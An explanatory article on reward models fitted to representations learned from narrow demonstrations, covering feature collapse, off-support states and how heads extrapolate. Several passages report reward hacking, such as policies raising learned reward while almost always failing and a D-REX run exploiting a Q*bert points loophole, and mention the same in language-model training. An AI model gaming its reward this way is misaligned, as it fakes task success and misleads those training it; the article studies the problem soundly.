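# Reward Models Built on Representations Learned from Narrow Demonstration Data

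## Rewards learned from demonstrations and the states they do not cover

Reinforcement learning scores a machine's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusts that behaviour to earn higher rewards. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to produce it. A reward model can learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone or something performing the task, usually successfully. It then has to score behaviour that does not appear in the demonstrations, and those scores may be wrong without anyone noticing.

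### States, policies and rewards

As a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate, the arm and its surroundings are in a state s at each moment. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, describe a robot's state as its joint positions and velocities, sometimes with the poses of nearby objects. A robot that works from cameras has images instead. The robot responds to the state with an action, such as a set of motor torques. A policy π maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A reward function gives each state a number r(s), and the return is the sum of these rewards over time, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less: r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

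An engineer could write a reward for the bowl by hand. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give the usual recipe: a distance to the target plus a success condition (the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open). This works for one task, but the next task needs another formula. For some tasks, the reward is too hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of driving, because a driver trades off many aims and would struggle to say how much weight each one gets. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, said the difficulty arises partly because the user understands the objective only implicitly.

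Behaviour cloning skips the reward and copies the demonstrator's actions. It is simple and widely used, but its mistakes compound, because one wrong action takes the robot to a state the demonstrator never visited, where the cloned policy has no data. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in states the demonstrator visits. If mistakes did not compound, it would make about one in 100 steps. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate a 2011 result of Ross and colleagues that the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes is T²ε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps and ε the error rate. Here T²ε is 100, which allows a mistake at every step. The bound falls to Tε if an expert labels the states the policy reaches, but this requires an expert on call.

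Sometimes a demonstration contains no actions that a robot can copy. A video of a human hand has no motor commands, and the hand may not do the task the way a robot would. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person scoops them all up, while a two-fingered gripper may have to take them one at a time. The goal still carries over to the robot. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

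Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Demonstrations alone therefore never determine the reward, and the learning method needs further assumptions to choose among the possible ones.

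### The usual pipeline

An engineer first trains an encoder φ on collected demonstrations. The encoder is a neural network that turns a state or an image into a short vector of features. These features, together with what they keep or lose of the state, are the representation. The engineer then freezes the encoder's weights and fits a reward head, a small function that turns features into a reward. The head is often linear, so r(s) = w·φ(s) for some weight vector w. Finally, the engineer trains a policy on r.

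Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, followed these steps for Atari games. Their demonstrations were ranked, so the data included worse play as well as better. After training and freezing the encoder, they fitted w with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that trajectory j beats trajectory i is exp(βRⱼ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)). Here R is the total reward that w assigns to a trajectory, and β is the degree of confidence in the rankings. Because φ is fixed, R equals w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the trajectory's feature vectors, and they had to compute Φ only once. This let them draw 100,000 plausible reward functions in five minutes on a laptop.

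Zakka and colleagues learned a reward without rankings. Their simulated agents had to sweep three objects into a target zone, and they collected 1,000 demonstrations for each type of agent. They trained the encoder to match moments of equal progress across videos. For a frame in one video, they found its nearest neighbour in a second video, then found that neighbour's nearest neighbour in the first, and penalized the encoder if this was not the original frame. The reward is the negative squared distance, up to a scale factor, between φ(s) and g, the average feature vector of the demonstrations' last frames. Expanding the square gives 2g·φ(s) − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖g‖², so this too is a linear head if the squared length of φ(s) is included as a feature. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder has to generalize to new states the learning agent encounters, although every demonstration was a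 success.

Reward models for language models have the same structure as the robot models. The state is a prompt with a response, and the features are the network's internal vector at the last token. The default design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a small linear head on that vector and outputs one number. Language reward models often differ from the robot models in their data, which are usually people's choices between pairs of responses, and in their encoder, which need not stay frozen. For example, the models in *CRISP* (2026) compute w·h + b from the last token's vector h, but training updates the whole network along with the head.

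### Occupancy and support

A policy's occupancy is the distribution of states it visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it over pairs of states and actions. For states alone, it is μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), the discounted share of time the policy spends in s. The return, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the average reward over the occupancy, so the returns of two policies under the same reward function can depend on its values in entirely different states.

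The demonstrations also have an occupancy, whose support is the set of states they cover with non-negligible probability. States outside that set are off-support, but they are not necessarily bad. For example, the gripper that moves pens one at a time passes through states the human hand never did, and still fills the cup. The definition is also less precise when states are images, because no camera frame repeats exactly. Whether a new frame counts as covered depends on how similarity between frames is measured, which in practice the encoder often determines.

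### Why training a policy finds the errors

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, r(s) = r*(s) + e(s). Over the states a policy visits, the average learned reward is therefore the average true reward plus the average error. Training pushes up this sum, and the objective does not distinguish between its two terms. The policy can raise the sum by moving the bowl to the plate, which increases the true reward, or by moving to states where e is large and positive, which increases the error.

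A reward model can have a small average error on the demonstrations and still have a large error on the states a policy visits. Suppose the error is +10 in one of every 1,000 demonstration steps, always in the same state, and zero in the rest. The average error is only 0.01, but a policy that finds that state and stays there collects an error of 10 at every step. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the policy's average error by the product of two factors. The first is the root-mean-square error on the demonstrations. The second is the root-mean-square, over those same demonstrations, of the ratio between how often the policy visits each state and how often the demonstrations do. In the example, the product is 0.316 × 31.6, or 10, which matches the policy's actual error. If the policy visits a state that the demonstrations never do, the second factor is infinite and the bound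 places no limit on the error.

Reward exploitation here means a policy raising its learned reward without doing the intended task; most of the literature calls this reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues define it more strictly. They start from a base policy and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy had. Their definition lets the proxy and the true reward differ without limit wherever the base policy rarely or never goes, and they found such divergence in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, as well as in language-model training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) built a method that optimizes for the worst true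 reward compatible with the correlation. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward for states and actions the base policy never visits, so their guarantee covers only policies that avoid them.

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to close a microwave door. For the reward, they used Robo-Dopamine, an existing model that scores progress from images. The 20% of training checkpoints with the highest learned reward closed the door 0.5% of the time. With their own reward, which scores the latest movement instead of the current position, the success rate was 100%. This comparison covers one task and was run by the competing method's inventors, so it is weak evidence about which reward is better in general. It does show that the learned reward can rise during training even when the policy almost always fails.

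Liang and colleagues argue that a reward must be more accurate the more strongly it is optimized. A reward used to pick the best of several finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, but training a policy involves searching for behavior that scores highly, which can expose any error in the reward. They also object to the popular practice of checking whether a reward model gives later frames of a successful demonstration higher scores, because any score that increases with time will pass.

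### Three ways for demonstrations to be narrow

"Narrow data" can mean that there are few demonstrations, that all of them succeed, or that all of them take place in one scene with one set of objects. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

A shortage of demonstrations leaves gaps between the recorded paths. More recordings of the same kind will fill those gaps but do little to fill the others. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,953 demonstrations of a robot handling parcels and annotated the mistakes. Even in a dataset this large, they found only 18 mistakes, covering 461 frames, compared with more than 584,000 frames with stage labels, and every episode still ended in success.

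Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give two reasons why robot datasets contain few failures. Failing on purpose takes robot time and can break hardware, and the people who assemble datasets tend to filter failures out because imitation learning is meant to learn from expert behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) describes the same imbalance. Tian and colleagues also compared three robot reward models with human judges who had ranked real robot attempts. The models ordered pairs of attempts as the humans did 72 to 77% of the time on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. In one video, a robot that has to lift a lid without hitting a bowl hits the bowl, and the reward from all three models stays high.

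They attribute the drop from easy to hard tasks to missing failure data. The drop could have other causes, since hard tasks are also harder to see and to judge, but they report that showing one of the models real failure videos brought it closer to the human rankings. Artificial failures are easier to get than real ones. They are often made by playing a video of a success backwards, but Wang and colleagues note that the result can be physically implausible. For example, a dropped bowl does not retrace the path it took when the gripper lifted it.

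*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives clear examples of demonstrations that cover too narrow a range of scenes. In one, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person means to teach it to keep liquids away from electronics, but "avoid laptops" fits the demonstrations equally well. In another, the demonstrations show a paintbrush being packed into a bag for an art class, and the learned reward may then give modelling clay an arbitrary value. More demonstrations of packing paintbrushes, whether successful or failed, would not fix this.

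### Head error and encoder error

When r(s) = w·φ(s) is wrong in an off-support state, the fault can lie in w or in φ.

The reward head can assign the wrong reward in a new state even when the features describe that state correctly. Suppose one feature measures how far the bowl has travelled towards the plate. In every demonstration, the reward should rise with this feature, and the bowl stops at the plate. A policy that pushes the bowl past the plate towards the table's edge raises the feature above any value in the demonstrations, and a linear head keeps adding reward. More generally, let w be the head's weight vector, φ(s) the feature vector of state s, and v a direction orthogonal to every feature vector in the demonstrations. Then, for any number c, the weights w and w + cv give identical rewards on all the demonstrations, but their rewards in a new state s differ by c(v·φ(s)). The demonstrations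 give no basis for choosing between these weights. Reward labels for a few overshoots would provide one, though the head might need to be nonlinear to fit them.

Labelling more data for the reward head cannot correct an encoder that discards information the reward needs. In every demonstration the bowl stays upright, so an encoder can do well in training without recording which way up it is. A policy may then drop the bowl on the plate upside down. If φ gives the upright and upside-down bowls the same vector, w·φ gives them the same reward for any w. This is an example of feature collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove a limited version of this result, showing that any reward that depends only on a progress score must treat a successful and a failed movement equally when they end at equal progress. Information can also be lost before the encoder, when the camera does not capture it. Liang and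 colleagues tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on real robot videos and found none that signalled when the decisive view was missing.

The distinction affects whether measuring uncertainty can reveal a bad reward. If we fit a hundred reward heads on the frozen encoder, they may well disagree about the overshooting bowl, since the demonstrations did not constrain the reward in that direction. But the encoder discards the bowl's orientation, so the heads disagree exactly as much about the upside-down bowl as about the upright one, which is very little because upright bowls are common in the data. Only an encoder that kept the orientation could expose this mistake, and training several encoders on the same upright bowls may or may not produce one.

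## Choosing an encoder: what demonstrations teach it and what they leave out

The upside-down bowl got full reward because the encoder had discarded the bowl's orientation. Whether an encoder keeps such a property depends on its training objective (the quantity it learns to predict) and on how much the property varies in the training data. We can work through the arithmetic with a simpler example.

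### A gripper that never drops anything

A gripper carries an object to a goal. Let x be the gripper's progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal in steps of 0.1, and let y be 1 if the gripper holds the object and 0 if it is empty. There are 22 possible states, and the task is complete only when x = 1 and y = 1. Every demonstration starts after the grasp and ends in success, so y = 1 in every frame, and the demonstrations cover 11 of the 22 states.

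Suppose an engineer trains a linear encoder φ(s) = ax + by + c to predict progress. Since y is always 1 in the demonstrations, the prediction there is ax + (b + c), which is perfect whenever a = 1 and b + c = 0. Both b = c = 0 and b = 5, c = −5 satisfy this, so the two encoders agree on every demonstration. For an empty gripper at the goal, however, the first outputs 1, the same as for a completed task, and the second outputs −4.

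The demonstrations do not determine which of these encoders is learned, but the training procedure usually does. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and among the weights that fit the data, b = c = 0 has the smallest penalty. The encoder therefore learns φ = x, which gives an empty gripper at the goal the same value as a success. (The two values are not exactly equal, because weight decay also shrinks a slightly and b makes up some of the difference. With a penalty strength of 0.001, the best b is about 0.0025, so the two states differ by that much on a scale from 0 to 1.) Starting the recordings before the grasp would not help, because it would add empty-gripper frames only at x = 0, and φ = x fits those too.

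### What each objective keeps

Recordings rarely come with progress labels, so researchers train encoders on quantities they can read off the recordings themselves.

Temporal distance is the closest substitute for labelled progress. Brown and colleagues trained an encoder and a single linear layer to predict, from the features of two random frames in one demonstration, how many steps apart the frames were. The features then have to encode how far the task has progressed, but not necessarily anything that stays the same from start to finish, and they may encode time itself. When the features were plotted over a game of Breakout, breaking a brick often caused a small spike, but many features mainly tracked how long the game had been running.

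Value-Implicit Pretraining (VIP) shapes the feature space instead of predicting the distance as a number. According to *VLD* (2025), it pulls the first frame and the goal frame of a video together in feature space and pushes the frames between them apart. The features then change smoothly over time, and similarity to the goal indicates progress. This matters for a reward like that of Zakka and colleagues, which is a distance in feature space, but VIP still doesn't train the encoder to keep y.

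Frame ordering uses less of the same information. Rank2Reward, an earlier method that *TimeRewarder* (2025) discusses, predicts which of two frames came later but not by how much. Any feature that rises throughout the demonstration is enough to make this prediction, including one that jumps at the start and barely changes near the goal. Ordering also treats every later frame as better, which is wrong when the demonstrator has to retreat before advancing. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) show an expert that moves away from a drawer before pushing it shut. They point out that a reward trained on this expert would encourage a robot to move away first, presumably even if it starts in a good position to push.

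Temporal distance also depends on the demonstrator's speed. Among Zakka and colleagues' simulated agents, the longest stick took about 48 steps on average to sweep the objects into the zone, and the gripper took about 111. Their reward is based on temporal cycle-consistency, which avoids this problem by matching frames between videos. For frame t of one video, with features u, the method averages the features of all frames in a second video, weighting frame k, with features vₖ, in proportion to exp(−‖u − vₖ‖²). It uses this average instead of the single nearest frame so that small changes to the encoder change the loss. It then compares the average with every frame of the first video in the same way, which gives a probability for each frame and hence an expected frame number μ. The loss is (μ − t)². If the encoder gave every frame the same features, μ would always be the middle of the video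 and the loss would be large near both ends, so the features have to distinguish the stages of the task to keep the loss low.

The features do not have to distinguish one agent's body from another's, which is what Zakka and colleagues wanted. But they do not have to encode y either. Adding a coordinate equal to y would leave the loss unchanged, because that coordinate would have the same value in every feature vector and cancel out of every difference u − vₖ.

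In tests by Zakka and colleagues, policies learned the sweeping task faster with this reward than with rewards from an ordinary photograph-trained network, a goal-frame classifier or two other learned encoders. The advantage over the classifier and the two learned encoders held when the learning agent's body type was missing from the demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, an arm that hit the drawer without opening it still received partial reward for approaching. Zakka and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the true reward stays at zero and gives the learner no feedback on partial progress. However, it also means that the arm can collect some reward without ever opening the drawer.

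An inverse dynamics model predicts an action from the features of the frames before and after it. Training one requires recorded actions, which videos of people lack. Brown and colleagues note that an inverse model can be accurate while attending only to the agent's own movement. In the gripper example, the motor command can be inferred from the change in x, and the object matters only if its weight alters how the arm moves. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, an earlier exploration method, used inverse dynamics to ignore variation unrelated to the agent's actions. That may suit exploration, but a reward can depend on things the robot does not control, such as whether someone's hand is in the way.

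A forward-dynamics model predicts what comes next from the current features and the action. Brown and colleagues included one to make the features record short-term changes in the surroundings. Predicting the next image requires features with enough information to reconstruct it, but when the target is the next feature vector, an encoder can achieve zero error by mapping every state to the same vector. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module avoids this trivial solution by not training the encoder on the forward error. *Sensorimotor World Models* does train the encoder on that error, but adds an inverse-dynamics loss, on which the trivial encoder would do badly. Both methods prevent total collapse, but neither ensures that the encoder preserves y. No recording shows an empty gripper moving away while the object stays behind, so the model never has to predict that outcome.

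Autoencoding makes the network redraw the whole image from the features, but the loss adds up errors over pixels, so leaving out something small adds little to it. Brown and colleagues used autoencoding to counterbalance their other objectives. Their redrawn Space Invaders images tracked the enemy ships but seemed to omit the player's ship. They suspect that the features still contained the ship and that the decoder, which draws the image, left it out. A decoder can also draw things that the features do not record. If the object is always in the gripper in the demonstrations, the decoder needs only the gripper's position, x, to draw both in the right place.

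All these objectives compute their loss from recorded frames, and y = 0 never appears in those frames, so the loss doesn't depend on how φ would respond to it. That response depends instead on the network's initial weights, its architecture and penalties such as weight decay. An encoder can also leave out a property that does vary in the frames, if that property always varies along with another one. For example, if a lamp comes on whenever the drawer opens, an encoder that records the lamp doesn't need to record the drawer.

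### Feature collapse

Real encoders are nonlinear and take images rather than x and y. A picture of an empty gripper has different pixels from a picture of a full one, so the two rarely get identical features, but their features can still be close to varying degrees. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe feature collapse as the case where the features of unfamiliar inputs fall onto those of familiar ones. They explain that a network may discard much of its input when a spurious correlation is enough to predict the training data. Several training methods penalize feature collapse, for example by tying distances between features to distances between inputs.

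No head, linear or deep, can separate two states whose features are identical, as with the upside-down bowl. Nearly identical features are almost as bad, because the rewards that a linear head gives two states can differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖. With the gap of 0.0025 from the gripper example, a linear head would need a weight of about 400 to separate success from failure by one unit of reward, and every ordinary step of progress would then change the reward by about 40.

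In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about how such losses arise in image classifiers. They split an image into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, which mark it as, say, an X-ray. They assume that the two are independent and that all the training images come from one domain. Under these assumptions, an encoder retains no information about the domain features if it keeps everything it needs to predict the label and discards as much of the rest as possible.

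The theorem is of limited help with the gripper because it measures retained information as the mutual information between a property and the features over the training data. If a property never varies in that data, this is zero for every encoder, including one that would respond strongly to an empty gripper. The theorem also assumes ideal compression, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice.

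Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned classifiers on 11 datasets from single domains, such as microscope images of colon tissue, and tested whether the features could still be used to detect images from unrelated datasets, such as handwritten digits. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many foreign images it accepted. A detector based on the colon classifier's confidence accepted 53% of them. Part of this failure was due to the detector, since one that measured distances to the nearest training images in the same classifier's feature space accepted 13%. The same distance test with frozen DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, accepted 0.0%. Averaged over ten of the datasets, the distance test accepted 26% of foreign images with the fine-tuned features and 0.9% with the frozen ones. So the fine-tuned features had lost much,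 but not all, of the information that distinguishes colon tissue from handwriting.

The follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), describes the same mechanism as in the gripper example. Features that do not vary with the label get almost no gradient, and weight decay discourages the network from using capacity on them. Yang and colleagues found that a network with 2,048 available dimensions effectively used about 5 for the colon images, which had six classes in training, and about 308 for photographs of rocks, which had five. They attribute the difference to the variety of the rock photographs within each class. This suggests that varied recordings would make an encoder keep more information. But using many dimensions did not ensure that the useful ones survived. In the 2025 experiments, the distance test accepted 62% of foreign images on the rock dataset,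 far more than on colon. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem on the rock dataset to outliers, such as a picture of a marble countertop.

All these networks were classifiers, so the percentages are of little use for predicting how often a reward encoder will collapse, but the explanation of why collapse happens applies to reward encoders too.

### An ablation on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested how the encoder's training objective affects a learned reward. They trained encoders with 64 features on 12 ranked demonstrations per game. Some encoders used only a ranking loss, which trains them to predict the better of two demonstrations. Others used four self-supervised losses (inverse dynamics, forward dynamics, temporal distance and autoencoding), and the rest used all five. The remaining steps, from fitting linear heads to training policies, were the same for all encoders.

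Each cell below gives the average game scores of two policies, one for each of two ways of picking a reward from the many plausible ones. Brown and colleagues appear to have swapped their labels for the two between tables, so each cell lists the lower score first.

| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised losses only | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 / 4,276 | 144 / 180 | 5,505 / 5,870 |
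| Breakout | 32 | 390 / 410 | 360 / 367 | 391 / 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 / 479 | 0 / 0 | 135 / 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 671 / 675 | 674 / 683 | 606 / 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,396 / 1,482 | 391 / 396 | 961 / 1,119 |

With the self-supervised losses alone, the policies did much worse than the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Enduro, but about as well as with any alternative in Breakout and Seaquest. A plausible explanation is that these losses train an encoder to represent whatever moves, changes or takes up space on the screen, which includes what the score depends on in some games but not others. In Enduro, the score rises when the player passes a car and falls when a car passes the player. Brown and colleagues saw features that followed these events in an Enduro demonstration, so an encoder trained on the screen images could learn this information.

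Despite these failures, the self-supervised encoders may have kept the relevant information in a form that a linear head cannot use, since a linear head can only compute a weighted sum of features. For someone building a reward with a linear head, this is as bad as if the encoders had discarded the information.

Brown and colleagues favour combining the losses, which gave high scores in most cases. The table supports this for Beam Rider but not for Space Invaders, where the ranking loss alone scored higher. The two Enduro policies trained on all the losses have scores that differ by more than a factor of three. Each average comes from 30 plays of one policy, so the averages do not show how much repeating the training would change the scores.

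Only the ranking loss gave the encoder information about which play was better. This required demonstrations that ranged from poor to fairly good, since equally successful demonstrations can't be ranked.

### Encoders trained on broader data

If narrow demonstrations leave y out, an engineer can use an encoder pretrained on much more varied images. Krack and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They froze it, along with a language encoder for the goal description, and trained only a small network on top. They kept the features of every image patch, because a single summary vector would lose spatial detail, and used two camera views so that one could show what the other missed.

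To fit the reward, however, they collected 770 trajectories from simulated tasks, mixing expert and random movement, because in their view a reward learned only from expert demonstrations is undefined in states the expert never visited. They used the simulator's own reward to decide which of two frames was better. When an expert completed a task, random actions took over and often undid the result. In the gripper example, data collected this way would supply the missing y = 0 frames, with labels.

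On new trajectories from the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of frame pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. Accuracy fell for larger differences, even though those pairs should be the easiest. Krack and colleagues explain that some nearly identical images have very different rewards, and that the model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips out of the gripper. So even with a broad encoder, two cameras and labelled failures, the model had some difficulty with the property in the gripper example.

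The model also did poorly on a task it had not seen. Its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 on opening a drawer, which it had learned to score, to 0.51 on closing one, where guessing gives 0.5. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's reward for closing, which is almost always zero during random movement and so gives little variation to compare with the model's graded scores. On expert trajectories, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. They also trained policies, but used the learned reward only as guidance alongside a true success signal. Those runs show that the learned reward can speed up training, but not what a policy would do with the learned reward alone.

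Work on image classification helps explain why a broad encoder can miss an empty gripper. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that with frozen DINOv2 features, only 1% of images from foreign domains went undetected, but 81% of images from unfamiliar classes within the same domain did. For colon tissue, the second figure was 100%. An empty gripper above a familiar table is a change within the domain, while a new table or a different camera is closer to a change of domain. A distance test on frozen features would therefore be more likely to flag a harmless new tablecloth than a missing object. Krack and colleagues' results suggest that the features may well contain the information about the object, but separating it from everything else takes labelled examples.

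Broad encoders also miss some kinds of change. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares several encoders and finds that none is best at detecting every kind. DINOv2 was best at detecting new kinds of object but could barely detect image corruption, because its training made it insensitive to corruption. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, was best at detecting a change of domain but was also weak on corruption. The encoders' scores were only loosely correlated, so using two may detect more kinds of change than using one.

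Fine-tuning a broad encoder on the demonstrations to make its features more relevant can reduce their breadth. When Yang and colleagues did the equivalent with DINOv2, the features used fewer and fewer dimensions as training went on, and detection of foreign images generally got worse. In 2025 they tested a safer arrangement, in which a frozen encoder first checks whether an image belongs to the domain and a fine-tuned encoder handles the images that pass. With the distance test, this cut the average acceptance of foreign images from 26% to 2.5%, but acceptance of unfamiliar classes within the domain stayed at 64%.

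### Adapting a vision-language model with a few demonstrations

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can serve as a reward model without any new weights. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked one whether a robot in a short video had completed its task. Given a plain description of the task, the model often output "yes" before the robot had finished. They trained a policy to place a nut on a peg, using these answers as the reward at every step. The learned reward rose, but the policy never succeeded.

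Demo2Reward leaves the vision-language model frozen and rewrites its instruction. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It makes T clips from each T-step demonstration. All the clips start at the beginning, and each is one step longer than the last, so those that end before the task is complete serve as examples of an unfinished task. A second vision-language model looks at the first model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on the clips. The score gives 100 times as much weight to the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected as to the share of completed clips correctly accepted.

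In a task where the robot moves a can, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut true positives from 100% to 68.8%. In another task, fitting a square nut, the model accepted only 6.7% of completed clips, down from 33.3%. When training a policy, it is often worth missing more successes to avoid false ones, because a missed success slows learning while a false one can teach the wrong behavior. Policies trained with the new instructions usually did better in simulation, and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained with a hand-written success test.

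Gumbsch and colleagues measured the zero on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the instruction, so it should be read with care. All the negative clips were also the early parts of successes. None showed a robot arriving at the goal without the object, so an instruction could score perfectly even if the model using it would count that outcome as a success. The wording of some instructions suggests that this is a real risk. For closing a box with its cover, two of three optimization runs produced an instruction that required the robot to lift the box off the table, which is not part of the task. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, one instruction required a small green dot near the spout. If such a dot appears in every successful ending, the demonstrations can't show that it is a worse criterion than the mug. Gumbsch and colleagues think these odd requirements better match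 how the model perceives the scene, and they report that policies trained with different instructions reached similar success rates. They also warn that the instructions could overfit if the visual conditions change.

A broad encoder may represent y, but that does not determine how the head uses it. If the features are (x, y), a linear head gives the reward w₁x + w₂y + w₀. The demonstrations can determine w₁ and the sum w₂ + w₀, but not w₀ alone, so the reward for an empty gripper at the goal, w₁ + w₀, could be any number. One labelled picture of that state would determine it, whereas with φ = x even a thousand would only push the head towards a compromise between success and failure. But a broad encoder has many more than two features. The version of DINOv3 that Krack and colleagues used produces 384 for each patch of the image, and a handful of similar demonstrations leaves most of the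 corresponding weights as undetermined as w₂.

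## Fitting the reward and predicting its values on unvisited states

A fitted reward head assigns a reward to every state, including states that no demonstration reached. In the gripper example, suppose the true reward is xy, so that progress counts only while the gripper holds the object. Every demonstration has y = 1, so the true reward in the recorded frames is x. If the encoder kept only φ = x, fitting a line to these 11 points gives r(s) = φ(s) with no error. The fitted reward is also correct for a full gripper at the goal (x = 1, y = 1), where both rewards are 1, but it is still 1 for an empty gripper at the goal (x = 1, y = 0), where the true reward is 0.

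If the encoder discards the difference between a new state and the demonstrated ones, as with the upside-down bowl, changing the reward head won't help. When the encoder does keep a difference, the new state's reward depends heavily on how the engineer fitted the head.

### Four kinds of fit

The simplest fit has no weights to learn. Zakka and colleagues scored a state by how close its features were to g, the average feature vector of the demonstrations' last frames. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖, with an encoder that reads a graph of the objects in the scene. This reward has a maximum of 0 at g and falls without limit as the features move away, so a state with very unusual features scores badly.

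An unfamiliar state is a problem when its features are close to g. Protopapa and colleagues acknowledge that several states can be near the goal in feature space and still fail the task, so they add a bonus that the policy earns only when a small classifier classifies the task as complete. However, the classifier's positive examples are the last frames of the demonstrations and its negative examples are the earlier frames, so its training data includes no failed attempts at the goal. They also remove the robot from the input graph and keep the objects, which may help more because an object left behind would keep the reward low wherever the gripper went.

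Averaging can also put g at a point that matches no successful state. Suppose half the demonstrations end with a lid at −1 on some feature and the other half end with it at +1. Then g = 0, and both kinds of success get a reward of −1, while a lid stuck halfway between them gets 0, the highest possible reward.

Progress regression trains the model to predict how far through a demonstration a frame occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. When two frames look the same, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of their labels. *TimeRewarder* gives the example of a hand that passes through one position twice, first four steps from the goal and later one step from it. The model estimates 2.5 steps both times.

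A more general prediction for unfamiliar images comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they found that the outputs of image and text networks tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the fixed bias terms.

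When progress labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the constant prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.5. If progress models follow the pattern Kang and colleagues found in other kinds of network, they will rate an unfamiliar state as about half finished. A policy that has barely started could then gain reward just by making the scene look strange, while a policy near the goal would lose reward by doing so. Kang and colleagues did not test progress models, and they found exceptions to the pattern, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network. A policy searching for high reward may well reach states that resemble adversarial inputs more than the rotated and noisy images on which the pattern held.

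*TimeRewarder* would have a safer default under this pattern. It predicts the signed time between two frames and trains on pairs in both orders, so its labels average 0 and a step between two unfamiliar frames would tend to earn nothing. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two simulated tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model scored those failures as partial successes. In another task, an arm made a window-opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward wrongly scored this as progress because it resembled the real motion, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the arm touched the handle. The comparison used one hand-picked failure per task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

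Ranking whole trajectories leaves more of the reward function undetermined, because the loss depends only on each trajectory's total reward. A reward of 10 in one frame fits as well as a reward of 1 in each of ten frames. If a feature with weight w has a total that is larger by Δ in the better of two trajectories, the loss for that pair is log(1 + exp(−wΔ)), which keeps falling as w grows. Training therefore increases w until weight decay or early stopping halts its growth. A linear head then extrapolates the trend beyond the data, as it did for the overshooting bowl.

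That is the intended behaviour when the aim is to do better than the demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method for this purpose. D-REX clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone, ranks the noisier trajectories lower, and fits a reward to the rankings. The best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, although in one of them, the game Q\*bert, it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In the ninth, Pong, the best run scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7.

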